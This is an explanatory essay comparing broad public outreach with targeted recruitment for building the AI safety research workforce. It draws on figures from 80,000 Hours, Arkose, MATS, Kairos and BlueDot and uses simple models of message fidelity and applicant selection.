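# Broad public outreach versus targeted recruitment for building AI safety research talent

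## What are the two strategies, and how do people enter AI safety work?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The technical work includes studying how a model arrives at its answers and testing whether it will mislead the people who run it. The policy work deals with laws, standards and the conduct of AI companies. The field is young and small, and its funders spend heavily to increase the number or ability of the people in it, which they call field-building or capacity-building.

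Field-builders disagree about how to find those people. Some favour broad outreach, which is communication open to anyone, such as videos, books, podcasts, press coverage and open online courses. Others favour targeted recruitment, in which an organisation seeks out particular people or groups for their expected ability or influence, usually through personal contact.

### A video and a cold email

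A YouTube film released in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, is a clear example of broad outreach. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and was an early source of AI safety's staff and money. The film is about *AI 2027*, a scenario by a small group of forecasters in which humans lose control of AI systems within a few years. It tells a story and assumes no knowledge of the subject. 80,000 Hours estimated the cost at about $160,000, including staff time. By late December the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of about 11 cents per hour watched. About 197,000 accounts had subscribed. The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what they did. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth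 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

Arkose, a small nonprofit, used targeted recruitment. Each week its staff wrote to between 200 and 500 machine-learning professionals to offer a call, and 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 Arkose held calls with 311 people, 179 of whom it had found by emailing researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. In calls averaging 37 minutes, staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, related open research questions to the person's expertise, and discussed specific jobs and grants. In a funding application, Arkose estimated the cost at around $1,000 per call, including its website and follow-up work. About half the participants gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That figure probably overstates the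 effect, since people answered just after a pleasant conversation and the other half gave no feedback. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money.

Arkose paid about $1,600 per hour of attention and 80,000 Hours paid 11 cents, a ratio of nearly 15,000 to one. The film's budget would have paid for about 160 of Arkose's calls. The ratio is weak evidence of which strategy is better, because the two projects reached people at different stages of the funnel, the path from first hearing of a subject to working on it, with people dropping out at each stage. Most of the film's viewers were at the first stage and will never apply for anything. The people on Arkose's calls could already do machine-learning research but lacked a reason to change topic and somewhere to start.

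### The route into research

A newcomer to AI safety research in 2026 usually passes through five stages: first contact, an introductory course, a bootcamp, a mentored fellowship and a job. First contact may come from a film or a book, but university groups are also a major source, according to surveys of people in the field. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 that works to bring strong newcomers into the field, pays and mentors the students who organise these groups. It reports that the network of groups has grown from a few dozen to nearly 100.

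Many people take the introductory course through BlueDot Impact, which runs free online classes in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken them. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or spread over several. BlueDot Impact also advertises that a quarter of its graduates reach relevant roles within six months. Some of that quarter must reflect a selection effect, which is a difference between people who join and people who don't that comes from how they were reached or chosen. Someone who spends 40 hours studying AI safety may well have already been heading for a job in it.

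Bootcamps are short and intensive. ML4Good (2026) planned four in Europe for the summer. It wanted applicants who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, and whose next goal was a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project of their own.

Selection becomes severe at the fellowship stage. A fellowship is a paid or mentored programme, usually lasting several months, that trains newcomers through supervised work. The best known is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. MATS trained 446 fellows in the four years to the start of 2026. Its basic programme runs for 12 weeks, and about three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. For the round that begins in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and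 $24,000 of computing. Applicants first write essays and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the empirical track then take standardised assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test, before mentors interview and rank them.

Kairos runs a larger programme, SPAR, which also pairs newcomers with a mentor for a research project. Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500, roughly one in twelve. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts AI safety organisations and researchers, runs the six-month Astra Fellowship.

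Fellows often go on to jobs in the field. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives a figure of over 80% for Astra's first cohort. These figures show that employers recruit from fellowships. They are much weaker evidence of how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, since fellows had already passed many tests to be selected. Entry is harder for people outside these programmes. Pranjal Garg, who surveyed the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR and two other fellowships in December 2026, writes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* of having spent some months applying for AI safety posts, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

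Established academics can skip the early stages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a set of open problems, and advises them to pick one whose language feels familiar and start proving things. It too lists MATS and SPAR as places to find a mentor for a first project.

### Size, growth and money

The most recent detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September of that year. McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many full-time equivalents each employed on AI safety, and arrived at about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The estimated total therefore grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. A curve fitted to the technical figures alone, from 2010 on, gives a growth rate of 21% a year.

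These figures are rough and include both overcounts and undercounts. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on risks from advanced AI, and the technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 staff. The undercount is probably larger. Another reader objected, and McAleese agreed, that the method counts people at AI safety organisations but misses academics and company researchers who do the same work under another label.

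Publication figures support that objection. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300). Some 600 full-time technical staff could hardly have written all of those. Even so, every estimate of the dedicated workforce is small. BlueDot estimates a few thousand people, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

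One funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has supported nearly all the training bodies described so far. It advises donors and makes grants, and has worked most closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014. Its capacity-building team, which focuses on AI but also covers other global catastrophic risks, gave over $150 million in 2025. By McAleese's count, that is more than $130,000 for every person working in AI safety at the time. In 2026 it committed another $50 million over two years to Kairos alone.

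### From fan fiction to film

The earliest recruitment relied on writing that anyone could read, but its length and style narrowed the audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who in 2000 co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published long essays on reasoning and AI on the web forum LessWrong. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel of more than 600,000 words. Silva, a critic of the field, describes the community that grew from such beginnings as dynamic but insular, and says it developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and canon.

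*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, put the argument in a form that academics could cite and dispute. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people worried about the technology, and university groups soon followed. Of the 70 entries in McAleese's technical list, five date from before 2016 and five from 2016 itself, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

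Students started the next programmes. BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and Stanford students started MATS the same year. Open Philanthropy paid university organisers directly for some time. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains that Open Philanthropy then passed this task to an organisation small enough to run the funding and the mentoring together.

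Works for a mass audience appeared in 2025. *AI 2027* was published online in April, and in September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. After more than a decade of newsletters, articles and podcasts, 80,000 Hours decided that "today's world calls for video". Its film about *AI 2027* has more than 10 million views, and it followed that with a film setting out the whole case for concern. Interest in training programmes rose steeply over the same period, but the films may have contributed little, since many of the new applicants to Kairos cited events in the news, such as the arrival of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

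### Who holds which view

The argument for broad outreach is that no one knows in advance who will turn out to be useful. Recruiters can list only people who already look promising, and there must be many others who could do the work but have never met a serious version of the argument. Telling them costs cents, and those who are interested can identify themselves by signing up for a course. BlueDot, which offers free classes and says too few people are working on the problem, takes roughly this view. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), 80,000 Hours aims beyond recruitment and says it is time for the general public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. Broad outreach might also find some of the generalists who run programmes and organisations instead of doing research, and whom Kairos now considers scarcer than researchers.

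Advocates of targeted recruitment reply that research output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a large share of it. If those few can already be identified, for example by a NeurIPS paper, then a film for millions is an indirect way to reach them. Arkose acknowledged that the field might lack highly talented researchers much more than researchers in general, and thought senior people were worth approaching either way. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck, considers the several hundred MATS alumni few relative to the scale of the problem, and looks for more talent among the staff of IT consulting firms, using LinkedIn résumés and a work trial of several days. Another attraction of personal contact is its fidelity, meaning how much of an idea's content and nuance survives when someone passes it on.

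The choice between the two strategies depends largely on how well anyone can predict who will do good research. If past papers and test scores are good predictors, having a skilled recruiter contact a short list of people will work better than broad outreach such as a film. But a short list based on poor predictors will leave out many of the people the field most needs.

Few organisations use only one strategy. Kairos assumes heavy-tailed returns to talent and focuses mostly on the top tenth or so of SPAR participants, yet it finds them through open applications and keeps seeding new student groups. MATS invites people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook" and then puts them through months of selection. Coefficient Giving funds films, open courses and selective fellowships. The practical question is therefore where the next dollar or hour should go, and averages from past projects are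 a poor guide. An hour of viewing cost 80,000 Hours 11 cents for its first film and 39 cents for its second. Arkose's response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director, partly because it had already written to its most promising leads. The value of each strategy also depends on how much of the other there is. A film does little for recruitment if its viewers have no course to take next, and a fellowship with twelve applicants for every place benefits from another thousand only if some of them are better than the people it would otherwise have accepted.

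## Does mass media distort the message and dilute the field?

Broad outreach costs little per person, but it could do harm if it spreads a distorted version of the argument or makes a bad first impression. In the 2010s, when effective altruists were deciding how much press coverage to seek, they developed two models of this problem that are still relevant to AI safety recruitment.

### The fidelity model

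In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, set out the fidelity model, which places every way of spreading an idea on a scale according to how accurately it transmits the idea. Vaughan starts with the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. The message changes because each player has to understand, remember and repeat it. Passing written notes would introduce only a few errors, for example through bad handwriting, and a forwarded email would probably reach the last player unchanged.

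The comparison is imperfect, because newspaper readers do receive the words the journalist wrote. Vaughan worries that a short format has no room for the qualifications attached to effective altruism's many connected ideas, so readers come away with something that resembles the original but differs in important ways.

Vaughan judges a channel on four components. Breadth is how many ideas it can cover, and depth is how much nuance it can add to them. Environment is whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how people take it. On all four, a long conversation in person does well and a heated political argument on Twitter fails.

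The main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The full argument covers whether someone else would have done the job just as well, what each person is comparatively good at, and which skills and contacts they will need later. Its proponents had spelled it out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Headlines reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The people who gave the interviews had expected some distortion and accepted it to reach many more readers. The Centre came to think the extra readers weren't worth the distortion, and moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings.

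### The awareness/inclination model

Vaughan built partly on an earlier model of movement growth from Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). It describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about a movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. People high in both make up the movement, while those with high awareness and low inclination are its opponents. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. What Cotton-Barratt calls advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly raises their inclination.

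Whether publicity or advocacy is better depends on whether the movement's final size is fixed. Some movements have a natural final size, either because nearly everyone accepts the idea on hearing it or because only so much work needs doing. Publicity gets such a movement there sooner. But if the idea will remain controversial, people's impressions of it can change the final size, and advocacy is probably better.

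Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at a million. A controversial campaign would bring in 300 people now but permanently put off 1% of everyone who might join. At the movement's present size, 1% is only 100 people, fewer than the campaign would bring in. The campaign would also bring all future growth forward by a month, which adds about 82,000 years of work because 990,000 people have yet to join. But the movement would level off with 10,000 fewer members and so lose 200,000 years of work over the following twenty years.

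On these figures, the campaign is ahead for about the first eight years after the movement levels off and behind from then on. The time horizon therefore matters a great deal for AI safety. Cotton-Barratt notes that awareness becomes more important when early work is worth much more than late work. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within five years has little reason to give up recruits now for a larger field in the 2040s. The model also assumes that a movement's own members drive most of its growth. If outside events drive it instead, as when applicants to Kairos cited the news, recruiting someone today speeds up later growth much less. Goodwill could still matter within a few years, because AI safety policy needs political support and opponents can block it.

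A smaller example, with invented numbers, compares a wide channel with a narrow one. Of the people who watch a certain film and could do good safety research, 50 join the field and 5,000 do not. A series of personal calls recruits 20 people and puts nobody off. If the film does no harm, it recruits 30 more people than the calls. But suppose some of the 5,000 would have joined later through a friend or a course if the film had not put them off. The table subtracts these losses from the film's 50 recruits.

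| Share of the 5,000 put off | Net recruits if 5% of those put off would have joined later | Net recruits if 1% would have |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 48 |
| 12% | 20 | 44 |
| 20% | 0 | 40 |

If 5% of the people the film puts off would otherwise have joined later, the film does no better than the calls once it puts off 12% of viewers. If only 1% would have joined, the film does much better than the calls in every row. The result depends mostly on whether the people it puts off would have joined by another route. A garbled introduction might also make each recruit less useful. If it halved their value, the film's 50 recruits would count as 25, barely more than the calls bring in.

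Evidence about that alternative route is thin. Tom Gardiner, replying to Arepo's *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022), a critique of effective altruism's caution towards the press, described a friend who had been hostile to the movement's ideas. The friend came to respect Gardiner's views after about three months of almost nightly discussion, but never joined. Arepo doubted that a slower approach would win over many people who react badly to publicity. If that is right, the table's last column is closer to the truth. A film can also reduce the losses by aiming at people who are likely to be sympathetic. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* recommends something similar. The Centre concentrates on informing people who are already well disposed, because inclination is harder to change than awareness.

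### Garbled messages, unsuitable recruits and weaker ideas

Critics of mass media often merge three claims that each need separate evidence: that it garbles the message, that it attracts the wrong people, and that it weakens the field's ideas over time. "Dilution" can refer to the second claim, meaning a fall in members' average understanding or ability, or to the third.

Researchers could test whether a channel distorts the message by asking people what they learned from a headline, a film or a conversation and comparing their answers with the original. Neither Vaughan nor Arepo offers such a test, and personal accounts conflict. In the discussion of Arepo's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it because journalists had twisted their words. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation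 that promotes effective giving, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years and had only good experiences, but he mostly discussed charity, which is easier to explain than AI risk. Another reader, John Maxwell, suggested half in jest that people flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then compare the resulting articles.

Research on social networks gives some support to Vaughan's preference for meetings in person. *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas* (PNAS, 2021) describes a computer model by the sociologists Guilbeault and Centola, who assumed that a complex idea will not spread until enough of a person's contacts back it. Under that assumption, tight-knit groups spread such ideas much more readily than influencers with large followings. But the model covers whether people adopt an idea, not whether they understand it correctly,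 so a close group could spread a mistake just as efficiently.

The best way to test whether mass media attracts the wrong people would be to follow recruits who entered through different channels and compare their work after several years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, offered a rougher measure in reply to Arepo. In most surveys Todd had seen, only about 5% of effective altruists had come in through the media, although most people had heard of the movement that way. Todd inferred that press coverage creates few members and perhaps most of the opponents. Arepo answered that people are bad at reporting what first primed them to take an interest, and that most advertising annoys more people than it persuades. Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how good those recruits were.

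MATS provides limited but more direct evidence about AI safety. Before its summer 2023 round, it advertised on Twitter and through the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Staff expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker, but while applications were still open they had not seen a large influx from these sources. A selective programme can also reject weak applicants, though reviewing them takes some time. An open forum or student group doesn't screen people this way, so dilution is more likely to appear there first.

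Testing the claim that ideas weaken over time requires a historical record of what members mean by their main terms. Vaughan's example is "high-impact cause", a term effective altruists used for a large, neglected and potentially solvable problem with strong arguments behind it. After years of loose repetition, the term might come to mean any cause with some evidence and a plausible plan. Vaughan was unsure whether this was a serious danger.

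The term *alignment research*, which refers to work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may have weakened in this way. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that over the past decade the distinction between alignment research and work on making AI more capable lost most of its meaning. The essay is one participant's history, and it blames experienced insiders for justifying work on more powerful systems with increasingly strained arguments about safety. Those insiders had learned the ideas through years of reading and conversation, the channels Vaughan rates highest. If the essay is right, learning the ideas accurately at first gives people little protection against the later pull of money, status and influence.

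### The case against staying silent

Some critics accept the fidelity model but reject the conclusion that a movement should avoid social media. A campaigner who has advised politicians on their online presence compares the problem to meeting someone who knows you only through a mutual acquaintance. That person already has a picture of an "almost you", and if it is bad enough, they may never try to find out more. People will discuss effective altruism on social media whether or not its organisations take part, so a clear account from the movement itself, even a short one, may raise the average fidelity of what people see. The Centre's later summary is compatible with this view, since it encourages people to think about how to preserve nuance on any platform.

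Arepo similarly argues that if an organisation tells its supporters not to speak to journalists, a larger share of the coverage will come from its detractors. One of Arepo's examples is a hotel in Blackpool that gave free lodging to effective altruists working on their own projects. Residents turned away a reporter from *The Economist*, who wrote the article anyway and ended it with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about the noise. Holly Morgan, who was running retreats there, disputed parts of this account, saying that the hotel was full, its owner was away and the reporter had been told not to come. Nobody can know whether a warmer welcome would have produced a better article.

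Arepo's main example, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, is just as hard to interpret. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and hostile coverage of the movement followed. Arepo thought that years of varied earlier coverage would have reduced the damage. Todd argued the opposite, that journalists wrote so much about effective altruism because a book campaign that summer had made it fresh in their minds. Todd also recalled that the Centre minimized press engagement only from about 2017 to 2019 and then became much more open to it, which makes the 2022 coverage a poor test of the original policy.

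Arepo also argues that a diluted idea is not necessarily a bad one. The philosopher Peter Singer's case for animal welfare grew into an animal rights movement with a different philosophy, and his advocacy of veganism led some people to eat less meat without giving it up. Arepo thinks both have been good for animals. The analogy works well for public support, where a rough grasp of the issue may be enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. The analogy works less well for researchers. Eating less meat still spares some animals, but a researcher who only half understands why a safety method might fail could spend years on work that doesn't help.

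Much also depends on the kind of mass media. Vaughan's list of better channels includes books and podcasts, which are open to anyone, so the model supports some forms of broad outreach. A long film by 80,000 Hours does better than a headline on breadth and depth, and it lets the organisation address its audience without a reporter or headline writer in between. It does badly on feedback, because the presenter cannot see what a viewer has misunderstood. Depth also depends on how long people watch. Dividing the hours watched by the views for the *AI 2027* film gives about nine minutes per view, which is much longer than people spend on a headline but much shorter than one of Arkose's calls.

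The field's largest funder of training now favours more outreach of this kind. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving concedes that such work can misrepresent key ideas to broad audiences and alienate potential sympathisers. The grantmaker still calls for more writing and video that might reach new audiences, believing that past field-building has done more good than harm. That belief is a best guess about the field's whole record, including Bankman-Fried's actions, rather than an estimate of mass media's effects.

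### The 2023 charges against rapid growth

In 2023, critics raised similar worries about the training programmes. They said the programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, steering talented people into work that makes AI more capable, and bringing in newcomers who were naive or too deferential. MATS called these concerns real and important and published an answer to each.

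MATS replied that its alumni were creating some of the jobs. Three had started teams or organisations that hired other people, and one of these was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. MATS also expected more funders and employers to enter the field. It counted alumni who went back to universities or companies as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills that might later get them hired to do it, a standard that almost everyone would meet.

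The prediction about employers was right, since McAleese's estimate of the workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Alumni had more mixed experiences. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. It reported that 78% were working on alignment, including 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing research independently, which may mean living on short grants. One respondent, who had been applying for safety positions for years, found such grants too stressful. Only the 49% figure is directly relevant to a charge about jobs, and the number of people the field can absorb has changed since the survey.

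The charge about capabilities is potentially more serious, because a recruit who speeds up dangerous AI does more harm than one who fails to find work. MATS answered that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community, asked applicants demanding questions about safety, and paid much less than an industry internship. The stipend has since risen from $4,800 a month in summer 2023 to about $6,900, which lowers the pay barrier. Still, 30% of the alumni in the 2024 survey would have taken part for nothing, which suggests money was not the main attraction for many of them.

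MATS estimated that one additional median fellow in safety outweighs five to ten additional median capabilities researchers, because it thought most capabilities researchers do unimportant work and safety has more easy problems left. At five to one, a programme would do more good than harm unless over five-sixths of the people it added to AI went into capabilities. MATS thought it very unlikely that even one to five people per round would do so.

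The argument's weak point is its reliance on the median. If a few researchers account for most progress, the harm depends on who switches to capabilities work and where they go. Only one of the 72 survey respondents reported working on capabilities. MATS also disclosed two more cases from people who responded too late to be counted, so alumni who were slow to reply may be more likely to have left safety work. Two of these three people worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability, so their jobs were very different from the unimportant work MATS had in mind.

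One of those two described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The survey relied on alumni to classify their own work, but *What just happened?* argues that researchers' own labels are unreliable. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. The developers could present it as alignment research because a model that looks things up might be more honest, and several people joined the project for that reason. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought billions of dollars into AI development.

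The essay also blames training from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Against this, the essay cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a small model trained this way to a model more than a hundred times larger that was trained only on examples. Whoever is right about ChatGPT, a researcher on either project could honestly have ticked "alignment" on a survey. MATS's figures therefore show that few alumni think they are working on capabilities, but they don't measure the effects of the alumni's work, which the critics were asking about.

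MATS said it taught fellows to learn how their mentors think without simply adopting their conclusions ("download but don't defer"). A month into the programme, each fellow had to submit a plan that named the danger they were addressing and explained how their project would reduce it. Seminars presented opposing views, and MATS housed fellows with people from other research groups to expose them to different ideas. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

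MATS's measures are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how fellows think afterwards, and the 2024 survey gives only hints. Among alumni, 82% rated their peers as a major source of the programme's value and 72% said the same of mentorship, which fits MATS's claim that fellows learn from one another as well as from their mentors. One respondent thought the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which could describe either a good education or the deference that critics feared.

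Later ratings by mentors provide some evidence about ability. MATS (2026) found that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from its sixth round to its ninth, so mentors did not see fellows getting worse. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows' skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. They do not rate independence of mind, and would be poorly placed to judge it, since a fellow who agrees with them may seem perceptive. Mentors may also have adjusted their standards to the fellows they had.

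The stable ratings are also a weak test of rapid growth. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications in the sixth round and 1,296 in the ninth, an increase of only 9%. Applications jumped to 2,210 in the tenth round, in summer 2026, but mentors had not yet rated those fellows when MATS did its analysis that May.

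## When does a larger applicant pool yield better researchers?

A larger pool could help a selective programme even if the average applicant gets worse, because the programme can turn away the weak applicants that publicity brings. How much it helps depends on how far the average falls and how well the programme can identify the strong applicants. The choice matters most if a few researchers do much of the valuable work, which people on both sides of the recruitment debate believe.

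### How unequal is research output?

Counts of scientific papers support that belief. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number who publish one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. According to *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, Derek de Solla Price later showed that about 6% of publishing scientists produce half of all papers.

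More recent figures are slightly less extreme. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) cites a survey of 17,211 academics in 11 European university systems, in which the most productive tenth did about half of the research. *Top performers and top journals* (2026), which gives more weight to papers in prestigious journals, found that the top tenth's share in Poland ranges from about a third to more than half, depending on the discipline and period. In many ordinary jobs, the top tenth of workers produce only about a quarter of the output, according to 80,000 Hours' evidence review *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021).

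Grants are also distributed unequally, though not extremely so. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis found in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026) that among 1,323 American computer scientists with public research grants, the median total was 8 grants and the highest was 79. A log-normal curve, which arises when many separate advantages multiply one another, fitted the upper end of these totals best. A power law, in which one or two people can hold a large share of the total, fitted badly.

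Both sides of the debate cite this inequality. If a few people matter so much, recruiting one of them is worth more than recruiting dozens of average people. But missing one is also a large loss, which is a reason to search more widely. 80,000 Hours advises employers in such fields to invest heavily in both advertising and selection.

Each argument assumes that someone can predict who the top few will be, either before contacting them or after they apply. A heavy-tailed distribution doesn't guarantee this, since lottery winnings are heavy-tailed too and no one can predict the winners. There is some evidence that research performance is more predictable. The 2024 study of top performance cites work that tracked 2,326 Polish full professors for up to 40 years and found that those who were highly productive early on were much more likely to be so later. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*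 (2024) quotes an older finding that scientists who enter the most productive group rarely drop out of it in the next period.

Success can persist for other reasons, however. Early papers bring grants, students and citations, which make later papers easier. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) describes a model meant to separate ability from luck. In this model, a scientist's impact is the product of the number of papers they write, chance, and a personal factor called Q that stays fixed through their career. The model's supporters say that some scientists have too many highly cited papers for luck alone to explain. But *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that citation habits might produce the same pattern. If authors cite a few papers at random and copy other references from those papers' lists, work that already has citations attracts more, whatever its quality.

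80,000 Hours notes that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict how much contestants later publish. This link is harder to explain away, because pupils earn the scores before they have any papers to cite. In the same review, 80,000 Hours expects future output in such fields to be heavy-tailed, but less so than past output, because some of the past inequality was luck.

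### The selection formula

A standard formula shows how the size and quality of a pool combine with the accuracy of selection:

Expected ability of those chosen = pool mean + (correlation of screen with ability) × (spread of ability) × (selection intensity)

The pool mean is the average ability of all applicants. The spread is the standard deviation of their ability. If ability follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of applicants are within one spread of the mean. The screen is whatever the programme uses to rank applicants, such as essays, tests or interviews. Its correlation with ability runs from 0 for a useless screen to 1 for a perfect one.

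Selection intensity is the difference between the chosen applicants' average score and the whole pool's average, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, it depends only on the fraction chosen. The top 20% average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 2% average 2.42. The formula multiplies intensity by the correlation between score and ability because high scores are partly due to luck. If the correlation is 0.5, applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean will average only one standard deviation above it in ability.

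Suppose a programme has 100 places and can recruit from either a narrow pool of 500 people with a mean ability of 0.5 or a wide pool of 5,000 with a mean of 0. Ability is measured in standard deviations, and the standard deviation is the same in both pools. The narrow pool has a selection intensity of 1.40, so if selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the expected ability of those chosen is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 1.20.

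| Correlation of screen with ability | Narrow pool | Wide pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.48 | 1.69 |

The wide pool does better when the screen's correlation is above 0.49, which is the gap in means (0.5) divided by the gain in intensity (1.02). With a poorer screen the narrow pool does better, because the programme can't find the best people among the 5,000 and the average matters more.

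The gap in means matters just as much. A recruiter who could assemble 500 applicants averaging a full spread above the wide pool would do better with them unless the screen were nearly perfect. This is why emailing people who have published at NeurIPS is attractive, but at Arkose's response rate of 2.3%, getting 500 replies would take about 22,000 emails.

Each extra applicant also adds less than the last. Going from 500 to 5,000 applicants adds 1.02 to the intensity, while going from 5,000 to 50,000 adds only 0.75. However, a wide pool probably varies more than a narrow one, which the example ignores. If its spread were 20% larger, the pool would contain more exceptional people, and the same test would identify them better because its errors would be smaller relative to the differences between applicants. A screen with a correlation of 0.5 in the original wide pool would now have a correlation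 of about 0.57, and the result would rise from 1.21 to 1.65.

### Adding a wide pool to a narrow one

Programmes rarely have to choose one pool. A fellowship that already draws on student groups and personal contacts can also advertise on YouTube and then pick the best 100 from all 5,500 applicants. The result depends on whether the selectors consider which pool each applicant came from.

They should do so because a test score is only partial evidence. If two people have the same high score, the one from the stronger pool is probably better, since the other's score is more likely to be due to luck. The next table extends the example. In the third column, selectors combine each applicant's score with the average of their pool, and in the fourth they rank everyone by score alone.

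| Correlation of screen with ability | Narrow pool only | Both pools, allowing for source | Both pools, score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 1.80 |

Adding the wide pool improves the intake at every level of screening accuracy if selectors account for which pool each applicant came from, though it makes little difference at an accuracy of 0.3. If they ignore the source and the screen is inaccurate, the extra applicants make the intake worse. At 0.3, ranking by score alone gives 88 of the 100 places to people from the wide pool, many of whom were lucky on the test, whereas accounting for the source gives the wide pool 20 places.

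Selectors may know little about how the pools compare, and their beliefs may reflect prejudice. They often use the prestige of an applicant's university to adjust for where the applicant came from. If they overrate prestige, they will lose some of the benefit of searching widely.

### The cost of screening

Every extra applicant takes time to review. The first reviewers of applications to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI spend about ten minutes on each, according to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay from early 2023. At that rate, the 4,500 extra applicants in the wide pool would take 750 hours to review. A programme with no extra staff time must look at each person less closely, and the correlation will fall. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 if the programme interviews the narrow pool but 0.4 if it skims applications from the wide one. The narrow pool would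 then yield 1.34 and the wide pool 0.97.

The usual remedy is to screen in stages, with a cheap test first and careful review for those who pass. For its summer 2026 round, MATS had language models do the early grading. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
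| Ranked by at least one research group | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

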